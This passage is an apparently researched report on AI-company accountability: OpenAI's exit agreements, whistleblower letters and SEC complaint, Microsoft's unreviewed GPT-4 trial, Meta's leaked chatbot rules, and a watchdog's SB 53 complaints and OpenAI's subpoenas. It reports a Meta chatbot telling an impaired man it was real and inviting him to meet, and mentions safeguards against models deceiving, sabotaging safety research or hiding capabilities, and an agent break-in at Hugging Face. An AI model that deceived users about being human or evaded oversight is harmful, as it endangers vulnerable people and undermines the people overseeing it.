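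By 22 May, Piper had hundreds of pages of documents that could be used to check that last claim. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of staff, had signed a separation letter under which the recipient had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman himself had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023.

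Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. They make his apology less convincing, but a chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading every clause. Kwon's position is harder to explain, because he told staff that the team had caught the problem only about a month earlier, yet the letter he signed stated the condition plainly. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about whether Altman's statements contradicted what he had signed.

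Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former employee, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he knew. The declaration was part of an attempt by twelve former employees to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI says he is using the courts to slow it down. Musk's interest in the case does not make Markov's accusation false, but it is still the word of one former employee.

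### What OpenAI withdrew

On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had already signed, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. It wrote to former staff that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed, which meant that Kokotajlo would keep his.

Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's information confidential, and the company kept its power to decide who could sell equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and added, "we don't expect that to change". Vox noted that OpenAI had not promised to let critics take part in every sale.

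Publication almost certainly made OpenAI drop the equity threat sooner. The company had used the terms for five years and was still pressing people to sign that spring. It disowned the threat just after the first article appeared and offered to release former staff only as the second was coming out. Publication probably also made the change broader, because Altman's first apology had done much less for people who had already signed. OpenAI might have dropped the threat anyway, since Kwon said his team had noticed the problem in April.

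Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company. Current employees had a personal reason to object, because they held the same kind of units and would face the same agreements when they left. This fits Wiblin's argument that AI companies respond to outside criticism partly because they fear losing staff. The episode is a weak guide to how a company would respond to a disclosure about a danger to the public, because such a disclosure would not threaten its employees' money.

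### The open letter of June 2024

On 4 June, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation. OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring over an alleged leak. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

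The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
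4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories argued that whistleblower law left a gap because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Broad confidentiality agreements barred them from raising those risks with anyone but the companies themselves. They added that companies had only weak duties to share what they knew about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had also advised Haugen, represented the group without charge and made the same argument to Roose.

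OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and that employees could already use channels such as an anonymous integrity hotline. The signatories, however, wanted a "verifiably" anonymous system, whose users would not have to trust the company's word that it could not identify them. Their system would also have sent reports to people outside the company.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because somebody has to decide when the other channels have failed. If each employee decides, anyone who loses an internal argument could claim the right to publish. The signatories tried to limit this by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they argued, staff should stay free to take their concerns to the public. This gives companies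 a reason to build such a process, but doesn't settle who would judge whether it was adequate.

It is hard to credit the letter with a specific change. OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle two weeks earlier, in response to Vox. It has since published a policy on raising concerns, but by then it was also under pressure on the subject from a senator and a complaint to a regulator.

### The GPT-4 test in India

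Some reporters were unimpressed by the insiders' evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the *New York Times*, and that Microsoft had denied it. It also acknowledged that the agreements might explain why the insiders had said so little.

The complaint concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran together. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing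 was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that more research had shown that Bing "did run a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. Microsoft had confirmed the central claim, but not Kokotajlo's account of how the board reacted. OpenAI's published reply was a general statement that it was proud of its safety record.

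Some readers saw Microsoft's denial but not the correction, because the NZ Herald ran the first version of Roose's story. They could reasonably have concluded that the insiders' one checkable claim was doubtful.

Some of the evidence had been public for more than a year. In February 2023 Bing's chatbot told Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine, and a week or so later Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the same chatbot months earlier. Those users could see that it behaved oddly, but only an insider could connect the strange replies to a missed review, because users had no way of knowing which model they were using or that a safety board should have approved it first.

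The test came up again in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. This account puts more of the blame on Microsoft. It also implies that someone at OpenAI knew of the plan in advance, while Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from complaints. Both could be true if the people who gave the advice did not tell the board.

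The trial was small, and the missing review does not prove that it harmed anyone. The missing review matters because AI companies cite voluntary safeguards like this board when they argue that they can supervise themselves. Microsoft had bypassed the board without its own spokesman knowing. It corrected its account after publication, but neither company announced a penalty or a new rule in response to the article.

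More complaints about testing followed in July, when employees told *The Washington Post* that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date it had set itself. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley cited this report alongside the exit agreements in a letter to Altman (Grassley, 2024). He was concerned that the agreements might be preventing employees from reporting problems to the government.

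### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous insiders complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator to which Haugen had also gone. Their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. Grassley's office received a copy of the letter and gave it to *The Washington Post*, which reported on it on 13 July.

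They relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can therefore punish a company for the wording of a contract without proving that the contract silenced anyone. The rule also applies to private companies, since they sell securities to investors.

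The lawyers objected to four features of OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential, which would hide any illegal terms in them.
- Employees had to give up their right to whistleblower awards.

Losing an award could be expensive. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties over $1 million. The fraud research by Dyck and colleagues suggests that such rewards can make people more willing to report. They also give whistleblowers and their lawyers a financial interest in a case. The insiders' law firm called the agreements illegal in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*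 (2024), but this was still one side's allegation.

OpenAI had already withdrawn the non-disparagement clauses by then, but that did not necessarily protect it from a penalty. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to rewrite it and contact people who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements that hindered its clients from going to the SEC. The insiders' lawyers wanted a similar case against OpenAI as a warning to the rest of the industry.

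Even a successful case would have filled only part of the gap the open letter described, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. The rule would not have protected Kokotajlo's interview with the *New York Times*, or a researcher who told a safety institute that a model was dangerous. To use the rule, an employee worried about rushed testing would probably have had to argue that OpenAI had misled its investors, as Haugen's lawyers had said of Facebook.

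The outcome of the complaint is unclear. Stephen Kohn, one of the insiders' lawyers, said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public since. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated the complaint and closed the case without saying so publicly.

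On 1 August, Grassley asked OpenAI for its revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and records of every employee request to give information to federal authorities. If staff had needed permission to contact a regulator, the company should have known how many had asked and how many it had refused. Grassley gave Altman two weeks to reply but, as a member of the Senate minority, could not force him to answer.

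## Meta's internal rules for chatbots, 2025

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published two articles by Jeff Horwitz about Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One described a confidential rulebook that allowed the chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The other reported that a retired cook died after setting out to meet a chatbot he believed was a real woman. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces both articles because they were part of the work that won a 2026 prize for beat reporting.

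Horwitz had broken the story of Haugen's documents for the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 and had joined Reuters less than two months before these articles appeared. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Hendrix (2025) asked him where the rulebook came from. Horwitz explained its purpose but not how he had got it.

### How Meta used the rulebook

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. When Meta's staff and contractors trained the company's models, they used it to check whether a model's answer to a request was of an acceptable kind. An unacceptable answer was a reason to adjust the model, but they could leave it alone after an acceptable answer, even a poor one. The document stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

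The rules therefore set a minimum standard. They allowed the people training a chatbot to leave certain kinds of flirting uncorrected, but did not instruct the chatbot to flirt. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

Reuters quoted rules on several subjects:

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
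| Children | Romantic or "sensual" conversation; praise of a child's looks | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Medicine | False information about treatments | Definitive advice, with wording such as "I recommend" |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech |
| Public figures | A false article about a living person, if it carries a disclaimer | Nude images of a celebrity |
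| Violence | Images of someone punching or kicking an adult | Images of death or gore |

The reason given for the rule on medicine was that "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Whoever wrote the rule seems to have considered whether an existing policy forbade the answer rather than whether the answer could hurt someone. The standards also did not restrict a chatbot from telling a user that it was a real person or suggesting that they meet.

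### What Meta confirmed and disputed

When Reuters asked Meta about the document, Andy Stone, a company spokesman, confirmed that it was genuine. He said Meta had removed the passages allowing romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on keeping users engaged.

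Stone said Meta was revising the document but had not changed other passages Reuters had flagged. Chatbots could still give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults. Meta declined to provide the new version and did not comment on the examples about race and violence. Five days after publication, the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) complained in a letter that it was unclear what the revisions covered.

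Speaking for Meta, Stone called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said already prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta said senior policy staff had never really meant to authorise such conversations. Horwitz pointed out that this was an operational document the company was using to train its model.

The passages on children contained sample answers and a written explanation of why those answers were acceptable. At least one person had therefore considered the question and reached the wrong conclusion, and the reviewers had not stopped it. Meta may still be right that its senior staff never intended the rule, because several departments can approve 200 pages without everyone reading each example.

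It is unknown how far up the company the decision went. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the companions boring. Meta had no comment on this either. If the account is accurate, the people writing the rules had a reason to make them loose, but it does not show that Zuckerberg knew about this rule.

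### Why a written rule mattered more than bad transcripts

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* had already published an investigation, also by Horwitz, in which Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with test users who claimed to be minors. On 27 May the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and counterparts from 27 other states wrote to Meta about it. They asked the company to answer by 10 June whether it had removed safeguards to allow romantic role play, whether users under 18 could still access it, and whether Meta intended to stop it.

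The company can always dispute tests of this kind, because a language model gives different answers to the same request and a determined tester can often coax it into something its makers tried to prevent. Even a hundred bad transcripts don't show whether the company wanted the behaviour, tolerated it or failed to notice it. The rulebook answered much of that question for conversations with children, because it gave Meta's trainers written permission to accept the behaviour.

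Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, argued in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter when the people running a company adopt guidelines that permit the harm. Company decisions also leave records, so investigators can ask who proposed a rule, who signed it and how long it was in force, whereas they may never learn why a model produced a particular sentence.

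The rule also weakened social media companies' long-standing defence that they only host what other people write. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material differs from the platform producing it. She thought the difference was clear morally but not legally. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that documents like the leaked rules are some of the best available evidence of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies would publish more of them.

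### What the rules allowed and what the chatbots did

A rule that permits something is poor evidence of how often it happens. In its article on the rulebook, Reuters wrote only that the standards "have permitted" the behaviour. Global News republished the story, with equally careful wording, as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

The *Journal*'s tests gave some evidence of what happened in practice, and Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations with minors inconsistently. A Reuters reporter who tried several of Meta's characters found that they routinely proposed themselves as love interests and often suggested meeting in person. None of this shows how common the behavior was. Nearly a billion people used Meta AI each month by May 2025, according to the attorneys general's letter, but only Meta could have counted how many were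 children having romantic conversations with it.

The death that Reuters reported was that of an adult, Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76 and had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke. "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created, told him in flirtatious messages that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city, and he died three days later. His family gave Reuters the transcript, which is only about a thousand words long.

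The transcript shows what a Meta chatbot did, and the rulebook did not forbid it. But the rulebook's passages on children played no part in Wongbandue's death, and a reader of both articles could easily connect the two. Horwitz himself told Hendrix that there was "a lot of bad luck" in how Wongbandue died.

Other accounts were less precise. Gizmodo's headline said Meta had told its AI to be sensual with children, although the article explained that the rules covered what was allowable, not what was ideal. The Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about internal rules that "would allow" such exchanges (Hawley, 2025), but his office's press release the same day, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), accused Meta of training its chatbots to target children.

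A letter from 44 attorneys general (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025) contained three errors of this kind. It put Reuters' summary of the deleted passages in quotation marks, as if the words came from Meta's document. It said that Meta had approved romantic role play with children as young as eight, but in the text Reuters quoted, that age came from an example about praising a child's looks. And it claimed that chatbots "are engaging in" apparently criminal conduct, though the rules showed only what Meta allowed. The *Journal*'s tests partly supported that last claim, although the conversation the earlier letter described in most detail was with a tester posing as a 14-year-old. Skrmetti's office went further than the letter and wrote of "sexualized roleplay" with eight-year-olds.

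The numbers also became less exact. A letter to Meta from Senator Edward Markey's office cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that found 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. In a second letter, on 18 September, Hawley wrote that more than 70% of American children "are now using AI chatbots". If he meant the same survey, he changed its finding from teenagers to children in general, and from use at least once to current use.

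These mistakes did less damage than the misreading of Facebook's Instagram survey in 2021. Meta had already admitted that the passages were wrong, so criticism of them did not depend on the exaggeration.

### The official inquiries

Hawley opened a Senate inquiry on 15 August, the day after publication. He asked for every draft and version of the standards, the products they governed, and records showing who decided to change the standards and when. Meta had until 19 September to reply. Hawley was in a stronger position to press for documents than Grassley was when he wrote to OpenAI in 2024, because Hawley, unlike Grassley then, belonged to the Senate majority and chaired the relevant subcommittee.

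The 44 attorneys general, from 42 states and two territories, wrote on 25 August to 13 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They threatened to use all their powers against companies that knowingly harmed children, but asked no questions and set no deadline. A week earlier, Texas had opened its own investigation into Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Meta AI Studio, which lets users build characters. According to PPC Land, however, that investigation concerned privacy and deceptive mental health services.

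On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. The companies were Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The commission also asked how they developed and approved characters, which was close to the question the rulebook had raised. But it issued the orders under its 6(b) authority, which is for studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so any penalty would need a separate case.

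Hawley widened his inquiry after three parents testified to his subcommittee that September about harm chatbots had done to their children. He gave Meta until 17 October to produce more documents, including any internal research on children that it had suppressed, delayed or dropped. He also sent requests to four other companies, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that Zuckerberg declined to testify and that Meta handed over some material.

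Neither federal inquiry appears to have published findings by late 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, still listed the Senate investigation as under deliberation in June 2026. The public therefore still does not know the answers to Hawley's most useful questions: who approved the passages on children and how long they were in force.

### What the report caused

The deletion of those passages is the result that can most confidently be credited to Reuters. Meta had approved the passages, was still using them that summer, and removed them after a reporter asked about them. It did so before publication, although Markey's letter gives the impression that Meta waited until the report was public. Hawley's first inquiry is almost as clear a case, since he opened it within a day of the report and asked for the document by its title.

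The report strengthened the attorneys general's campaign, which had begun in the spring. Many of those who signed the August letter to the whole industry had also signed the May letter to Meta alone. *If You Harm Kids, You Will Answer, Attorneys General Say* (Mobley, 2025) wrongly credits the leaked documents with prompting two senators to act in April, four months before Reuters described the documents.

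The Federal Trade Commission had several reasons to act. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which is not a Meta product. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) says that she had encouraged a study of this kind. The Meta report probably made the inquiry more urgent, but the commission might well have started one without it.

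The report had the least effect on state legislation. New York and Maine had already passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, which might have helped Wongbandue had it applied to his chats in New Jersey. Meta had backed a federal bill to bar states from regulating AI, but the bill failed in Congress. California's legislature was considering chatbot bills before August, and the governor signed one, SB 243, in October 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required companies to take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors. It does not clearly forbid romantic conversations that don't include such images.

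Meta's changes went beyond deleting the passages. In late August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content with teenagers. BABL AI links this to criticism from both parties and the letter from the attorneys general. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, but let them keep using the main Meta AI assistant. By then it faced both the chatbot inquiries and lawsuits over its treatment of children, so the report was at most one cause of this decision.

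Adults gained much less. The attorneys general put the rules on false and demeaning content outside the scope of their letter, and nearly all the official responses concerned children. Within days of the report, Robert Mahari of Stanford pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that the man who died was an adult. He feared that policymakers would concentrate on age limits and leave other vulnerable people with little protection. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates in Manhattan.

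## Campaign groups, their funders and OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 to 2026

Reuters could describe Meta's chatbot rules only because it had a document that Meta had kept private. Campaign groups rarely have such documents. In 2025 and 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, challenged OpenAI mainly with public material. OpenAI demanded to know who was funding the group's work. That is a reasonable question about almost anyone who publishes claims about AI companies, including their rivals, newspapers and political committees.

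### What went into The OpenAI Files

Field reports in *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*, an article in The Verge, that Tyler Johnston, founder of the campaign group the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting public information about OpenAI. In June 2025 his group and another campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project, published the results as *The OpenAI Files*. The report is about 50 pages long and covers OpenAI's restructuring plan, the integrity of its chief executive, Sam Altman, its record on safety and openness, and conflicts of interest.

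The report's section on restructuring is a good example of the method, because it puts an old OpenAI promise beside the company's new plan. OpenAI once capped investors' profits at 100 times what they had put in, so that if it ever built AI able to do all human work, the proceeds would go to humanity. By 2025 it was planning to remove the cap. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but it could not claim that its critics had made it up.

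Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the source material included confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. Claims based on those conversations are harder for readers to check than claims based on public records. The public records also had gaps, and after a year of work the authors could offer only their best guess at OpenAI's corporate structure.

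The two groups were campaigning against the restructuring, which influenced what they collected. The Midas Project had organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures asking OpenAI to be open about its plans. The report's press release, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), called OpenAI an "unaccountable Big Tech giant" and accused Altman of lying repeatedly. People who set out to compile concerns about a company have little reason to list the promises it kept. The report is therefore useful evidence on each item it documents, but a poor basis for judging whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

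It also did not stop the restructuring. OpenAI became a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025.

### Whether OpenAI broke its own safety framework

In January 2026 a California law, SB 53, gave this kind of comparison legal force. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must follow the framework and not mislead anyone about whether they are doing so. The law also has whistleblower provisions, but a watchdog can use the framework rules without help from insiders.

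The first test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal scheme for classifying models. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required safeguards at that level designed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

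OpenAI replied that it had not needed the safeguards because they applied only when high cybersecurity risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group had agreed. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

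The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that the company should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised, not what it had done. OpenAI's position is awkward because it published its narrower reading of the commitment along with the model whose compliance depended on that reading. If a developer can reinterpret a commitment on release day, the commitment will not restrain it much. But if regulators punish every loosely worded sentence in a framework, companies will write vaguer frameworks, and SB 53 leaves most of the content up to them. Johnston himself described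 the law's demands as a low floor.

Fortune updated Nolan's article on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. Readers who saw only the first version could more easily have mistaken the allegation for an established fact.

Johnston's group made a second complaint in September 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, said the company would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each risk would get a level from one to three, which would determine the safeguards. The group found no such levels in the documents for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting.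 Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

OpenAI said it complied with the law and had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its approach. That may be an adequate answer for cybersecurity, where it had rated Astra "critical", the highest level. It is a weaker answer for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess that risk separately. OpenAI could have assigned the missing levels without publishing them. An investigator could find out by asking for the internal assessments, but a watchdog can only note that the public documents do not include the levels.

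No official finding on either complaint appears to have become public by late November 2026. In February the California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. On 1 October the office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, about cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued the company six weeks later.

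The suit concerns a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also alleges that the company's promises about safety were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Like the Midas Project, Bonta compares what the company said with what it did, but nothing in the coverage suggests that he got the argument from Johnston.

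### OpenAI's demands to its critics

Before the first SB 53 complaint, OpenAI had tried to obtain the Midas Project's records. On 19 August 2025 a man brought legal papers to Johnston's home while Johnston was away. OpenAI's lawyers then emailed two 15-page subpoenas, one for Johnston and one for his group. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was trying to stop its restructuring. Neither Johnston nor his group was a party to the case.

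OpenAI asked whether Musk had paid for the group's work, and who else had given it money, how much and when. It wanted every document the group had about OpenAI's governance and structure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also demanded the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaign groups.

At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered Encode's subpoena to Calvin during dinner. Field reported that it requested all of the group's documents about SB 53 or the law's "potential impact on OpenAI". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly received a similar request about two other California bills. One was a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, and the other was a proposal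 that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Musk wanted to damage the company for his own financial benefit and that it was defending itself. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring, and Kwon thought Musk might be backing them. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder.

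Some of OpenAI's inquiry was legitimate, because the court would have wanted to know if Musk had secretly paid for a supposedly independent brief supporting his side. The suspicion that he was funding the groups was also more plausible for some than for others. One group OpenAI subpoenaed, the Future of Life Institute, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015.

The case for suspecting a link to Musk was much weaker for the Midas Project. Johnston said he had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year. Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that the group had also written that Musk ran his AI company, xAI, so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Kwon found it suspicious that the group had formed around the time Musk sued. The dates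 roughly match, since Johnston said in October 2025 that the group was 19 months old and Musk had begun suing OpenAI in early 2024, but the same dispute could have led other people to start a watchdog without his involvement.

The San Francisco Foundation, another recipient, said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Fortune (2025) reported that Calvin accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project.

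OpenAI's suspicion about Musk, even if well founded, would not explain why it needed Encode's documents on SB 53. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how a link between Musk and the groups would matter to the lawsuit. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on how to harmonise it with other standards, but Field wrote that the company had publicly fought the bill.

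Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, made the sharpest criticism from inside the company. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", said that speaking up was possibly a risk to his career, and warned against making OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The 2024 exit agreements had threatened employees' own money, whereas Achiam had nothing obvious to gain by defending outside critics. His post supports Wiblin's view that such critics can find allies among the staff, although there is little sign that it led OpenAI to withdraw the subpoenas.

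### What the subpoenas cost, and what the court decided

Answering a subpoena can be expensive even for someone who has done nothing wrong, because lawyers have to search the records and argue about what to hand over. Calvin said free legal help had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston also found a lawyer and learned he did not have to produce everything OpenAI had asked for. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

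The demands may also have put the groups' sources at risk. The Midas Project had notes of confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, as well as private information about people who had signed its open letter. Even if the group never handed anything over, people might now be less willing to talk to a watchdog for fear that the company could later obtain notes of the conversation.

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits. The nearest ruling concerned OpenAI's requests for documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company. In August 2025 a judge who had allowed some of these requests said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. At the end of the month, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge had blocked further requests about the offer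 for the time being. That suggests the court thought OpenAI had requested too much about the offer, but it does not settle whether the company could question Encode or Johnston.

A watchdog that wants companies to be open should expect questions about its own donors. It could answer the reasonable part of OpenAI's request by publishing the names of its large donors, with amounts and dates. It would not have to give the company its conversations with journalists, legislators or former staff.

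### Musk's lawsuit as a source of documents

Musk had an obvious interest in the suit. He had invested $38 million in OpenAI in its early years and left in 2018, and his company xAI joined the suit as a plaintiff, according to Fortune (2025). But the suit revealed records that no watchdog could have obtained.

Some records came from Musk's files. In September 2017 he emailed Altman that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure" (Fortune, 2025). Other records came from court orders. In July 2025 a magistrate judge told OpenAI to hand over documents about the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025). That autumn the court ordered Ilya Sutskever to produce a memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which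 the board had reviewed before it fired Altman (MLex, *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk*, 2025).

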